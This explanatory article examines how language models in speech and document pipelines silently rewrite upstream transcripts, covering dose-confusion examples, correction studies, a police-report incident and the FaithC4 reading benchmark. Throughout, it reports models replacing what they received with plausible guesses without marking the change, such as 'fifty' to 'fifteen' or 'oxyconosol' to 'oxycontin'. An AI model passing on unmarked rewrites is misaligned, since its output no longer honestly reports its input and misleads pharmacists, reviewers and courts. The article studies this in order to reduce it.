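# When language models silently repair upstream errors in multi-stage AI pipelines

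## What a silent repair is and why users cannot see it

Many AI systems work in stages. An upstream stage turns speech, a page image or a database query into text or data, and a downstream stage, here a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), works on the result. Speech systems now commonly use a language model to clean up the transcript, and Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* that such a model can silently rewrite what it receives.

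The rewriting follows from what language models do well. When a text contains a strange word, a model tends to replace it with a likelier one. The same thing happens when a model reads a scanned page, or receives a tool result that looks normal but is wrong. The likelier word is often right, but when it is wrong it looks the same as a right one, so users cannot tell what the first stage recorded from what the second stage guessed.

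### A dictated prescription

Suppose a doctor dictates an order for Toradol, a painkiller. A speech recogniser transcribes it as "toradol fifty milligrams at bedtime". A language model then adds capitals and punctuation, fixes drug names, and produces "Toradol, fifteen milligrams at bedtime." Another language model condenses the day's notes into a medication list, which a pharmacist reads. Nothing on the pharmacist's screen shows that the first language model changed fifty to fifteen.

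The example is invented, but this kind of confusion does happen. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) reports a phone order for 15 mg of Toradol that the listener heard as 50 mg. Staff gave the drug before the pharmacy had reviewed the order. In another case, a nurse gave 50 mg of hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, when the physician had said 15 mg, and the patient's blood pressure dropped sharply.

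### What the recogniser computes and what it hands over

A recogniser builds its transcript out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. Many recognisers then use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts at once, extends each by a token, and ranks them by their total score so far. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, list the data this produces for each token of the winning transcript: its score, its rank among the alternatives at that step, and the scores of the strongest candidates. A word's score can be the average of its tokens' scores.

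For the prescription, that record would show "fifty" in first place with "fifteen" close behind. A typical hand-off drops the record and passes on one string of text, which is the same whether the runner-up was close or far behind. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, point out that once a signal of doubt disappears at an interface between components, human oversight further along cannot restore it. Someone could still check the recording, if anyone kept it, but they would first have to suspect that the word was wrong.

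The obvious remedy is to send each word with a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the word is to be right. (A fuller remedy attaches a score and a history to each span, a stretch of text anywhere from one character to a phrase.) But a word that the recogniser dropped has no score, as Jia and Van hamme note, so the scores would not reveal a missing "not". A single score also doesn't identify the alternative word. A score of 0.75 on "fifteen" could mean that the alternative was "fifty" or "sixteen".

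The scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy. About 80% of the words scored 0.8 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the outputs into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that was right, giving bigger bins more weight. This average can hide a large gap in a single bin. On clean audiobook speech, Jia and Van hamme found that their recogniser's raw word scores were off by 1.67% on average and by 17.91% in the worst bin. Noise makes calibration worse. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested the medium-sized English version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, on speech in loud noise. About 11% of all its tokens were wrong but had a score of at least 0.7.

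### Repair, silent repair and over-correction

A repair is any change a model makes to an upstream result to make it more plausible, whether the change is right or wrong. Kudryavtsev and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for wrong words that become right, and call the opposite "damage". A repair is silent if the model passes it on without indicating that it changed or guessed anything. An over-correction is a repair to something that was already correct.

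Kudryavtsev and colleagues give examples from English medical dictation, where Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller Google model, corrected transcripts without access to the audio. It changed "forxa" to "forxiga", the drug the speaker had named. But it also changed "loss of hair", which was correct, to "loss of hearing", and "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin", an opioid, when the speaker had said "oxiconazole", an antifungal.

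The researchers picked these illustrations, so little can be inferred from them about frequency. The study found that, across three collections of recordings, the same model introduced at least one error into 13 to 32% of error-free drafts when it corrected its own drafts from text alone. Some of those errors were only differences in spelling convention.

Researchers mostly score transcripts with the word error rate. Line the transcript up with the correct text, count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divide by the number of words in the correct text:

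word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct text

The character error rate is calculated the same way but over characters, which suits Chinese, where no spaces separate the words. If the doctor said "Toradol fifteen milligrams at bedtime" and the transcript has "fifty", the word error rate is one substitution in five words, or 20%. The character error rate is three edits out of 37 characters, counting spaces, or about 8%. If the transcript had kept "fifteen" but lost the word "at", the word error rate would also be 20%.

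So the rate cannot distinguish a dangerous error from a trivial one. In the worst of the three examples above, "oxyconosol" and "oxycontin" each count as one wrong word, so the score stays the same even though a misspelling that would make most pharmacists stop has become the name of a real and dangerous drug.

### The arithmetic of a plausible guess

There is a standard account of why a system would print a word that the sound does not favour. It treats the signal as a true text that has passed through a noisy channel and come out distorted, and it looks for the text most likely to lie behind what arrived. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, trace the channel idea to Claude Shannon in 1948 and the method of weighing evidence against expectation to work at IBM in 1967 on reading printed characters. In symbols:

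P(text | signal) ∝ P(signal | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability of a text given the signal. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that this text would have produced this signal. The second is the prior probability of the text, before the signal is observed. A language model's version of this is its language prior, the probability it assigns to a text independent of the sound, image or data it is given. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be scaled to add up to one.

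Suppose the word in the prescription can only be "fifty" or "fifteen", the sound favours "fifty" by 3 to 1, and the context (this drug, this kind of order) favours "fifteen" by 9 to 1.

| Candidate | Probability of the sound, given the word | Prior probability | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fifty | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 25% |
| fifteen | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 75% |

The context outweighs the sound, making "fifteen" three times as likely as "fifty", so the system prints "fifteen". On these numbers that is the best single answer, but it is wrong one time in four. A pharmacist would call to check if the output read "probably fifteen, possibly fifty", but has no reason to when it reads only "fifteen".

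The result depends on how much weight the prior gets. Jurafsky and Martin describe raising it to a power λ, which engineers tune on test data. With λ at one half, the prior odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1 and the two candidates tie. With λ at 2, they grow to 81 to 1, and "fifteen" wins by 27 to 1 on the same recording. Many current systems have no such weight to inspect. Huo and colleagues observe that recognisers like Whisper do the whole job in one network, with no boundary between an acoustic part and a language part. The formula describes what a good guess would take into account, not a calculation that anyone can read off inside the model.

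The tidying model in the second stage has even less information, because it never receives the 3 to 1 odds from the sound. It receives only the word "fifty" and must rely on a general expectation of how often transcripts are wrong. If the doctor had spoken clearly and the sound had favoured "fifty" by 300 to 1, the formula would give odds of 300 to 9 for "fifty", or about 97%, and changing the word would be a mistake. But the model receives the same text in both cases, so if it repairs the mumbled "fifty", it will tend to change the clear one too.

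To guard against this kind of error in medicine, NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, from a US council on medication errors, advise prescribers to say "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero milligrams". If "five zero" on its own favours fifty by 100 to 1, and the two phrases fail independently, the evidence for fifty rises from 3 to 1 to 300 to 1, which an ordinary prior cannot overturn. The tidying model would also have to override two phrases instead of one to change the dose.

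A strong prior is most harmful to rare words. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the basic method, run on every word, tends to replace correct but unusual words, such as names, with more common ones. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a language model changing a correct "teased" to "asked". This may have happened because forms of "ask" appear 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only 7 times.

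### Missing evidence and overridden evidence

A model may fill a gap in its input, as when a cough drowns out a spoken dose, or it may override clear input, as when it replaces an audible "fifty" with a more probable number. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for models that read documents. It gives *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as an example of the first case. That study degraded images of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions until some characters were unreadable, and the right response was to leave those characters out. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tests the second case, using words whose letters were altered but printed legibly. A model that returns "problem" for "prbolem" had all the information it needed to copy the word.

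When the cough covers the dose, the sound favours neither reading, so the likelihoods are 1 to 1 and the formula returns the prior, which is 90% for "fifteen". That is higher than the 75% from the half-clear recording, so a system that reported its confidence would look surer with no evidence than with some. The 90% may be accurate about what doctors usually order, but it contains no information about what this doctor said, and it leads to errors for patients on unusual doses. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, raises the same concern that a model's reliance on its language prior may become a liability where the ink on old pages has gone.

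The two problems need different handling. When the evidence is missing, copying more carefully won't help, and the sound options are to ask again or to abstain, which means saying that the value cannot be determined. When the evidence is clear, the model should leave the word alone, because asking again wastes time. Many real cases, like the 3 to 1 recording, fall in between, and once a pipeline has discarded the scores, there is no way to determine how clear the evidence was.

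### Four routes to the same printed dose

Every row of this table ends with the same words on the pharmacist's screen.

| Doctor said | Recogniser wrote | Final text | What happened | What a mark on changed words would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fifteen | fifteen | fifteen | Right at every stage | Nothing, since nothing changed |
| fifteen | fifty | fifteen | A correct repair | "Changed from fifty": a call to the doctor confirms the dose |
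| fifty | fifty | fifteen | An over-correction | The same mark: a call restores the dose |
| fifty | fifteen | fifteen | The recogniser's own error, passed on | Nothing, since nothing changed |

A repair can also replace one error with another, as when "oxyconosol" became "oxycontin". Here too, marking the change would at least have shown readers the original.

In the worked example, the recogniser wrote "fifty" and the final text has "fifteen", so either the repair was right (the second row, 75%) or it was wrong (the third row, 25%). The mark is identical in both cases, so users can tell only that there is something to check. Three out of four phone calls to check the dose would confirm what is already on the screen. The mark also doesn't help with the last row, where the language model accepted a mistake that looked sensible. Only a low score from the recogniser could raise doubt there,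 and a system that marks low scores will sometimes mark correct words.

### Why a fluent error gets past people

A spell-checker can easily catch a misspelling like "graffe" because no dictionary contains it. Jurafsky and Martin explain that an error that forms a real word, such as "dessert" for "desert", is much harder to find because any word in the text might be the wrong one. Studies they cite put such errors at 25 to 40% of all spelling errors. When a language model repairs a garbled transcript and guesses wrong, it replaces an easily detected error with a real-word error.

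People also catch errors by noticing that something makes no sense. Pharmacy Times (2008) describes a nurse who took a spoken order for Risperdal, an antipsychotic, at 15 mg as needed for sleep. The order puzzled the pharmacist, who questioned the nurse, and she confirmed that she had heard Risperdal. The pharmacist insisted on asking the physician directly, which revealed the mistake. If a model had tidied the order before it reached the pharmacist, it might well have substituted a plausible drug or dose. If that substitution was wrong, the pharmacist would have seen nothing odd to question.

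An implausible order gives people a chance to catch the error, but they don't always catch it. The Pennsylvania advisory describes a spoken order of 5 mg of gentamicin, an antibiotic, for a premature baby, which the nurse took as 500 mg. A supervisor collected seven adult-strength vials from the night cabinet, another nurse gave the injection, and the error surfaced only when an ambulance crew asked what the baby had received.

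Showing the final version to the person who knows the answer works better. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, researchers at Cincinnati Children's Hospital found errors in 9.1% of 70 spoken orders that resident doctors had typed into a computer on ward rounds. When the resident read each entry back before leaving the room, they found no errors in 75 orders. The samples are small and most of the errors were harmless, but reading back clearly helped because the person who gave the order could check the entry. Phone autocorrect has the same advantage, since the writer knows the intended word and can see it change. In the prescription pipeline, the list goes to a pharmacist who never heard the dose rather than to the doctor who knows it.

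### Why people want repairs anyway

In both of the real fifteen-and-fifty cases, the prescriber said "fifteen" and the listener heard "fifty". A model that changed "fifty" back to "fifteen" would have been right both times and might have prevented an overdose. Under a rule against all repairs, the model would have left the error uncorrected.

The language prior also helps in less dramatic cases. Jurafsky and Martin work through the typo "acress". Based on spelling and word frequency alone, the best correction is "across", narrowly ahead of "actress". With the neighbouring words included, as in "versatile acress whose", the language model makes "actress", the intended word, 210 times as likely as "across". Lee and colleagues focus mostly on the harm from rewriting, but they grant that it can correct genuine errors. They object to its use where the exact wording matters, as in legal documents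 and medical records.

The gains are also larger where the recogniser was unsure, which a pipeline could exploit. The model in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* received the recogniser's confidence along with its text. On one test set, its corrections helped with 63.8% of the utterances on which the recogniser's confidence was below average, and with 17.5% of those on which it was above average. If a pipeline passes on only plain text, the correcting model has no information about where the recogniser was unsure.

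## Deciding whether a language model should correct speech transcripts

In the invented prescription example, the correcting model received only one line of text. Other pipelines also give the model the speech recogniser's alternative transcripts, or the recording itself. What the model receives affects how many errors it fixes and how many it adds.

### Three ways to correct a transcript

The simplest pipeline sends the recogniser's best text to a language model with an instruction to fix mistakes. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, used a prompt that allowed changes only to words, not to phrasing, and asked for the corrected text without explanations or comments, so every repair was silent.

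Some pipelines pass on several candidate transcripts, usually the recogniser's five best. For the prescription, the first candidate might have "fifty" and the second "fifteen", with everything else the same. Comparing them shows which word is in doubt and what the alternative is, but without scores it doesn't show how much more likely the recogniser rated the first.

The model can then pick one candidate or write a new transcript. Picking keeps it from inventing anything but limits it to the accuracy of the best candidate, while writing lets it restore a word that is missing from all five. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) compared the two for West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. With Qwen3, an open Chinese model, picking gave a word error rate of 14.7%. Writing lowered it only slightly, to 14.4%, or to 13.8% when the model was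 given three worked examples.

Engineers were using language models on lists of candidate transcripts long before chatbots. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, trace the practice from models that only scored the candidates to models that edit them. *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) credits Chen and colleagues with showing in 2023 that a large language model could write a new transcript from the list. Later researchers recast the task as filling in blanks or added acoustic features. According to Kudryavtsev and colleagues, researchers reported gains from systems trained on such lists, while models without this training, working from a single text, mostly made transcripts worse.

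In the third design, the model receives the recording along with the text. An encoder turns the sound into numbers that the language model can process alongside the words. In principle, the model can then distinguish a mumbled "fifty" from a clear one.

### Clean transcripts tend to get worse

Pulikodan and colleagues ran seven speech recognisers on three English test sets and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correct the resulting 21 sets of transcripts. The corrections lowered the word error rate in all 13 sets where it started above 7.6% and raised it, sometimes by very little, in all 8 where it started below 6.4%.

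Yang and colleagues found a similar divide with a different model, MiniMax-M3, which received five candidate transcripts. Without further guidance, it made transcripts worse for the four kinds of speech with initial error rates below 5% and better for the five with initial error rates of 7.9% or above. On financial news, 64% of its edits made a correct word wrong. Many such edits are small and fluent, like changing "home is" to "home's".

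A language model can reduce errors in a poor transcript but add them to a good one, because a good transcript has fewer wrong words to fix and more right words to break. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fixes 30% of the wrong words it receives and breaks 2% of the right ones. In a 1,000-word transcript with 150 errors, it fixes 45 and adds 17. In one with 20 errors, it fixes 6 and adds about 20, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.4%. The model breaks even at a starting error rate of 6.25%, which is the value of e at which 0.3e = 0.02(1 − e). Any corrector that sometimes breaks right words has a break-even point.

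The error rate above which correction helps varies with the material, and a high starting rate doesn't guarantee a gain. In *An Exploratory Framework for LLM-assisted Human Annotation of Speech Datasets*, Johnson, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o correct transcripts of company earnings calls, and the error rate rose. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) found almost no change when a model without training for the task corrected transcripts of impaired speech. The table shows word error rates before and after correction by models that had no special training for the task and no access to the audio.

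| Speech | Study | Correcting model | Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | Yang and colleagues | MiniMax-M3 | Five candidates | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Synthetic Russian science sentences | Kudryavtsev and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One text | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Financial news | Yang and colleagues | MiniMax-M3 | Five candidates | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Air-travel requests | Yang and colleagues | MiniMax-M3 | Five candidates | 7.9% | 6.3% |
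| Earnings calls | Johnson and colleagues | GPT-4o | One text | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Impaired speech | Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | Five candidates | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| English medical dictation | Kudryavtsev and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One text | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Political speeches | Pulikodan and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | One text | 20.3% | 12.4% |

The three rough transcripts that didn't improve contain drug names, company names or unusual speech, where knowledge of what people usually say is least useful. All these models are older or weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, and a better corrector would have a lower break-even point.

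Rules that restrain the model's edits also help. Yang and colleagues gave MiniMax-M3 a short file of rules that the model had written from its own scored mistakes, such as an instruction to keep the recogniser's exact word. On financial news, the share of its edits that did harm fell from 64% to 35%, and the error rate dropped to 4.3%, below the uncorrected 4.9%. On two of the cleanest test sets, though, the corrected transcripts were still 0.1 points worse than the uncorrected ones.

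### What the recording adds

Kudryavtsev and colleagues compared language-model correction with and without audio, using transcripts from separate speech recognisers. From text alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash introduced errors into 18% of the error-free transcripts for synthetic Russian speech, 4% for Russian audiobooks and 14% for English medical dictation. When it also had the recording, the rates were 3%, 3% and 7%.

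On the medical dictation, giving the model the audio also raised the share of spoken words it repaired from 2.1% to 3.3%. In one case, the recogniser had written "see you soon" for "seizure". The text-only model left the phrase unchanged, but the model with the audio corrected it.

The two conditions used different instructions, which makes them harder to compare. The text-only prompt forbade adding or deleting words, which ruled out the "seizure" repair, so the audio's advantage in repairs may be smaller than it looks. The drop in damage with audio is more convincing, because the text-only model did more damage despite having stricter instructions.

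Adding audio can also prevent a correct repair. Gemini correctly changed "forxa" to "forxiga" when it had only the text, but kept "forxa" when it also had the recording. The benefit of audio depends on the model. GPT Audio, an OpenAI model that received the same recordings and recogniser text, raised the error rate by more than eight points on two of the three test sets.

### Impaired speech and the Judge–Editor Agent

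People with dysarthria have trouble controlling their speech muscles, so their sounds are often imprecise. A recogniser may then produce ordinary words that the speaker never intended. Zheng and colleagues built a corrector for this kind of speech, called the Judge–Editor Agent. One language model compares five candidate transcripts, keeps the parts where they agree, and rewrites or merges the rest. The researchers instruct it not to invent content, especially names and numbers.

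The researchers tested it on 2,647 recordings. The recogniser's first transcript was perfect for 1,080 of them and contained errors for the other 1,567. The meaning score in the table comes from an automatic test of whether the content of the correct sentence follows from the transcript. Higher scores are better.

| Correcting model | Word error rate, all | Initially perfect | Initially faulty | Meaning score, initially faulty |
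|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.63% | 0% | 21.98% | 55.62 |
| Qwen2-7B, instructions only | 13.66% | 0.46% | 21.74% | 55.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on standard speech data | 16.96% | 5.05% | 24.25% | 59.90 |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on dysarthric speech data | 11.78% | 0.32% | 18.79% | 62.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on dysarthric speech data | 11.89% | 0.46% | 18.89% | 63.21 |

The results depended on the kind of speech used in training. The two models trained on transcripts of dysarthric speakers fixed many errors and introduced few. The Llama model trained on transcripts of standard speech introduced many errors into transcripts that had none. The paper's best reported reduction in error rate, 14.51%, is relative and covers only the faulty transcripts, where the rate fell from 21.98% to 18.79%. Over all recordings, the relative reduction is 13.6%.

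Having both the list and the freedom to edit also helped. The overall error rate was 13.25% when Qwen2-7B was trained only to pick a candidate and 13.33% when it was trained only to edit the top one, compared with 11.78% for the full system.

The model in the third row made the transcripts worse by word error rate, but its meaning score rose by more than four points, and four other measures of meaning or usefulness also rose. Spelling conventions explain part of this conflict. Of the perfect transcripts that the model damaged, 37.1% involved a contraction mismatch, such as "it is" for "it's", which counts as an error but doesn't change the meaning.

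That leaves most of the damaged transcripts unexplained. The paper also gives meaning scores only for transcripts that already had errors, so the scores don't measure how much meaning the model destroyed in the perfect ones. The scores come from other models rather than from the speakers, who could have said whether the text matched what they meant. This result shows that word error rate can undervalue a corrector, but it isn't enough to recommend this one.

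### Rare names and exact wording

The earnings calls that Johnson and colleagues used contain many names that may not be in a language model's training data. After GPT-4o tried to fix every error, the share of spoken names that appeared correctly in the transcript rose from 83.7% to 86.2%, but the share of names in the transcript that were correct fell from 91.6% to 90.2%. The model recovered some names but put others where they didn't belong. When it was asked to fix only the names, the share of names in the transcript that were correct fell further, to 87.9%.

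Both the uncorrected and corrected transcripts had "Miller" for Mueller and "Collado" for Collazo. These errors are hard to spot because Miller and Collado are real surnames. A little human help worked much better than an improved instruction. GPT-4o chose ten sentences with doubtful names, the researchers supplied correct human transcripts of those sentences, and GPT-4o applied the corrections to the rest of the call. It then got 91.1% of the spoken names right, and 93.8% of the names in its transcript were correct. A name that didn't occur in the ten sentences usually stayed wrong.

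Pipeline designers also need to decide what counts as correct. A doctor's note should leave out "uh" and write "postoperative" as one word, but a transcript for a court or a study of speech may need every hesitation. On medical dictation, Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that Gemini's output contained 6 instances of "uh" before correction and 14 after the model used the recording to correct the draft. The model was transcribing sounds it had picked up, and the scoring counted them as errors because the reference text left them out. Of the 182 extra words in the first drafts, 77 were halves of terms like "post operative" and "10 mg", which the reference text wrote as one word.

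So whether an edit repairs or damages a transcript can depend on who is reading it. If the designer doesn't specify which kind of transcript the reader needs, the correcting model will tend to produce tidy written prose.

### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent text with little or no relation to the sound. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, cite a patient's "probably i i had asthma", which Meta's SeamlessM4T recogniser transcribed as "The song is Erasmus." They used GPT-4o mini to check the output of about 20 recognisers for such inventions. For Whisper large-v3, it found them in 0.3% of clean audiobook clips, 4.5% of clips from medical conversations and 15.4% of clips from the US Supreme Court.

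These rates are rough because GPT-4o mini agreed with human judges on 60% of a sample of badly wrong transcripts, and the judges agreed with each other on 71%. Still, inventions clearly become more common as the speech gets further from clean reading. Atwany and colleagues also cite a study by Koenecke and colleagues of speech from people with aphasia, a language impairment. In that study, Whisper invented text about 1% of the time, and 40% of the inventions contained violent or otherwise harmful content.

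A correcting model can invent text too. In one of the earnings-call tests, GPT-4o added so much text that the word error rate reached 182%, nearly two errors for every word spoken. The researchers eliminated the problem by rejecting any correction that differed from the recogniser's text by more than 25%.

That check works because ordinary code can find the correcting model's additions by comparing the model's input with its output. The code can't find words the recogniser invented, since they are already in the input. A text-only corrector has no way to recognise them either. "The song is Erasmus" is a grammatical sentence, and even if the model flagged it as out of place in a medical conversation, it could only replace one guess with another. A person or another system has to check the recording.

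### One model that takes in speech directly

A designer can avoid the hand-off by using one model that takes in sound and produces the final result. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, compared the two designs on spoken commands, mostly for smart homes. The two-stage system was Whisper large-v3 followed by a Qwen2.5 language model, and the direct system was Qwen2.5-Omni, from the same family. The researchers trained both on the same written examples.

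The direct model was more accurate in noise. On one set of commands, the larger version produced exactly the right instruction 90.2% of the time in quiet conditions, against 89.7% for the two-stage system. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, the scores were 55.3% and 44.8%. The direct model's advantage was less reliable for details such as names and dates. On these, the smaller versions of the two systems were nearly level, and the two-stage system was slightly ahead in the loudest noise. The study covers one model family and one training run of each system.

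Two of its examples show what a reviewer can check in each design. When a user said "Heat down", Whisper wrote "Feet down", and the language model produced a command to deactivate an object called "feet". A reviewer can see the error in the transcript. In the other example, a user asked for rap music. Whisper transcribed the request correctly, so the two-stage system got it right, but the direct model ordered rock. With no transcript from the direct model, a reviewer has only the recording and the wrong answer, and can't tell whether the model misheard "rap" or changed it later.

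A reviewer could also ask the direct model for a transcript, but the model would write it in a separate pass, so it might not match what led to the answer. Developers with access to a model's internals can also examine its attention weights, which control how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that for invented words, nearly all the weight fell on text rather than audio. For other words, the audio gained weight in the deeper layers. A hospital or police department that buys a finished product will rarely have access to these weights.

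### Which stage failed in clinical and police records

A reviewer who has the intermediate text can trace most errors to a stage. The clinical cases below come from test recordings, not patients' files, and the corrections in the first three rows were made from text alone.

| Setting | Sound on the recording | First transcript | Final text | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dictation | loss of hair | loss of hair | loss of hearing | Correcting model |
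| Medical dictation | seizure | see you soon | see you soon | Recogniser |
| Medical dictation | oxiconazole | oxyconosol | oxycontin | Both |
| Medical conversation | probably i i had asthma | The song is Erasmus. | No correction stage | Recogniser |
| Police body camera | A film playing nearby | Not public | An officer turned into a frog | Probably the report writer |

The last row is a real incident from December 2025 in Heber City, Utah, where police were testing software that drafts reports from body-camera footage. A sergeant explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. If the recogniser transcribed the film's dialogue, it worked correctly, and the error was in the writing program, which treated those lines as events at the scene.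 Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) also places the failure there, but without the transcript this remains an inference. The department was testing two products, and FOX 13 News doesn't identify the one responsible.

The frog in the draft was obviously an error, but if the film had been a crime drama, the officer might have had to remember the scene quite well to notice a stray threat from its dialogue. Still, the same sergeant estimated that the software saved him six to eight hours a week.

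Draft One, one of the two products, can draft the narrative only after an automatic transcript is ready, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*. The officer then edits the draft and copies it into the report. In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF found that the software keeps no copy of the draft once the officer closes the window. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but it quotes an Axon product manager as saying "we don't store the original draft and that's by design".

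The missing draft matters when a transcript can't show where a sentence in the report came from. EFF gives the example of a report that says a person "made a threatening gesture". The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the model may have inferred it from the audio. EFF also describes a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening. A model could write this up as agreement or even a confession, and the harm would then come from the summary even though the transcript was accurate.

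In November 2026, uncertainty over who wrote a police statement affected an Arizona court case. Police had arrested a driver on suspicion of drunk driving, and the officer's statement ended with a notice that an AI tool had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's own account. The court commissioner wrote that he could not weigh whether AI had authored the allegations, found no probable cause and released the driver (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). The case could still return to court, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

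The Arizona statement shows that a general notice of AI use can cast doubt on a whole document when the notice doesn't identify which sentences the AI wrote. The statement isn't evidence of a transcription error, because nobody showed that any fact in it was wrong or that the tool had worked from a recording.

### Correct, leave alone or keep both

Correction makes most sense when the transcript is rough, the vocabulary is ordinary and the reader needs the gist, as with searchable archives of meetings. For impaired speech, the evidence favours a corrector trained on similar speakers over a general model with a good prompt. If the budget allows a model that also processes the audio, Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest using it on text from a separate recogniser. In their tests with Gemini, adding the audio led to more repairs only on such text.

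Leaving the transcript uncorrected is the better default when the recogniser already gets more than about 95% of words right, or when exact wording matters more than polish. Names and doses need particular caution. These are starting points, and a trial on a few hundred of the pipeline's own recordings would be more informative than any published threshold.

For medical, legal and police records, the pipeline should keep both the original transcript and the corrected one, along with the recording where the law allows it. The corrected text is easier to read, and the original lets a reviewer work out later which stage made a mistake. Text takes up almost no storage, so cost is a poor reason to delete either version.

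## Choosing a document reader that transcribes instead of rewriting

Programs that turn page images into text follow three main designs. A traditional character recogniser, such as the open-source Tesseract or docTR, finds the lines on a page and identifies the characters in each. A second design passes the recogniser's text to a language model for correction, as many speech pipelines do. The third uses a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to read the page and write out the text directly. Some vision-language models are general-purpose, like GPT and Gemini, while others are specialised readers trained mainly to transcribe documents.

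The designs tend to make different errors. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser that misread the name of the Visigothic king Liuva II as "Liuva 11", which a chatbot then repeated. A careful reader can spot that mistake. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-OCR, a specialised document reader, silently repaired the misspelling "ayreadl" on a page to "already".

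### How FaithC4 separates reading from guessing

On a correctly spelled page, copying a word and guessing it correctly produce the same output, so ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish them. Lee and colleagues built FaithC4, a test published in July 2026, where the two outputs differ. They took 1,455 web texts (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), changed about 5% of the characters in each, and printed each one sharply on a single page. The altered text is the correct answer, so a model that restores the original word loses points.

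The researchers altered words in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Random substitution replaces every letter, giving "xkpmewqi", and visual substitution replaces letters with others of similar shape, giving "stsndord". They left Chinese out of the scrambling test because it has no spaces between words. They altered only words with at least four letters and no digits, so FaithC4 doesn't measure how well a model copies doses, dates or sums of money.

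The test covered 15 systems: two traditional recognisers, five specialised readers and eight general vision-language models. The general models received a plain request to extract the text, with no mention of misspellings. On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.7 percentage points for the traditional recognisers, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialised readers, and by up to 6.9 points for the general models. The table gives results for nine of the systems on scrambled English. Figures in the last column are approximate because they are the product of the two columns before it.

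| System | Kind | Rise in word error rate (points) | Altered words read wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Restored words as a share of all altered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional | 0.1 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.2 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 0.6 | 1.2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Specialised | 1.4 | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% |
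| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 3.4 | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.9 | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.3 | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.9 | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. The paper's text says olmOCR rewrote more than half of the altered words, but its table calculates that share from only the words the model got wrong. Of every 1,000 scrambled words, olmOCR copied about 952 correctly and restored about 28. Those restorations are still a problem for a court transcript, but a much smaller one than the 59% suggests.

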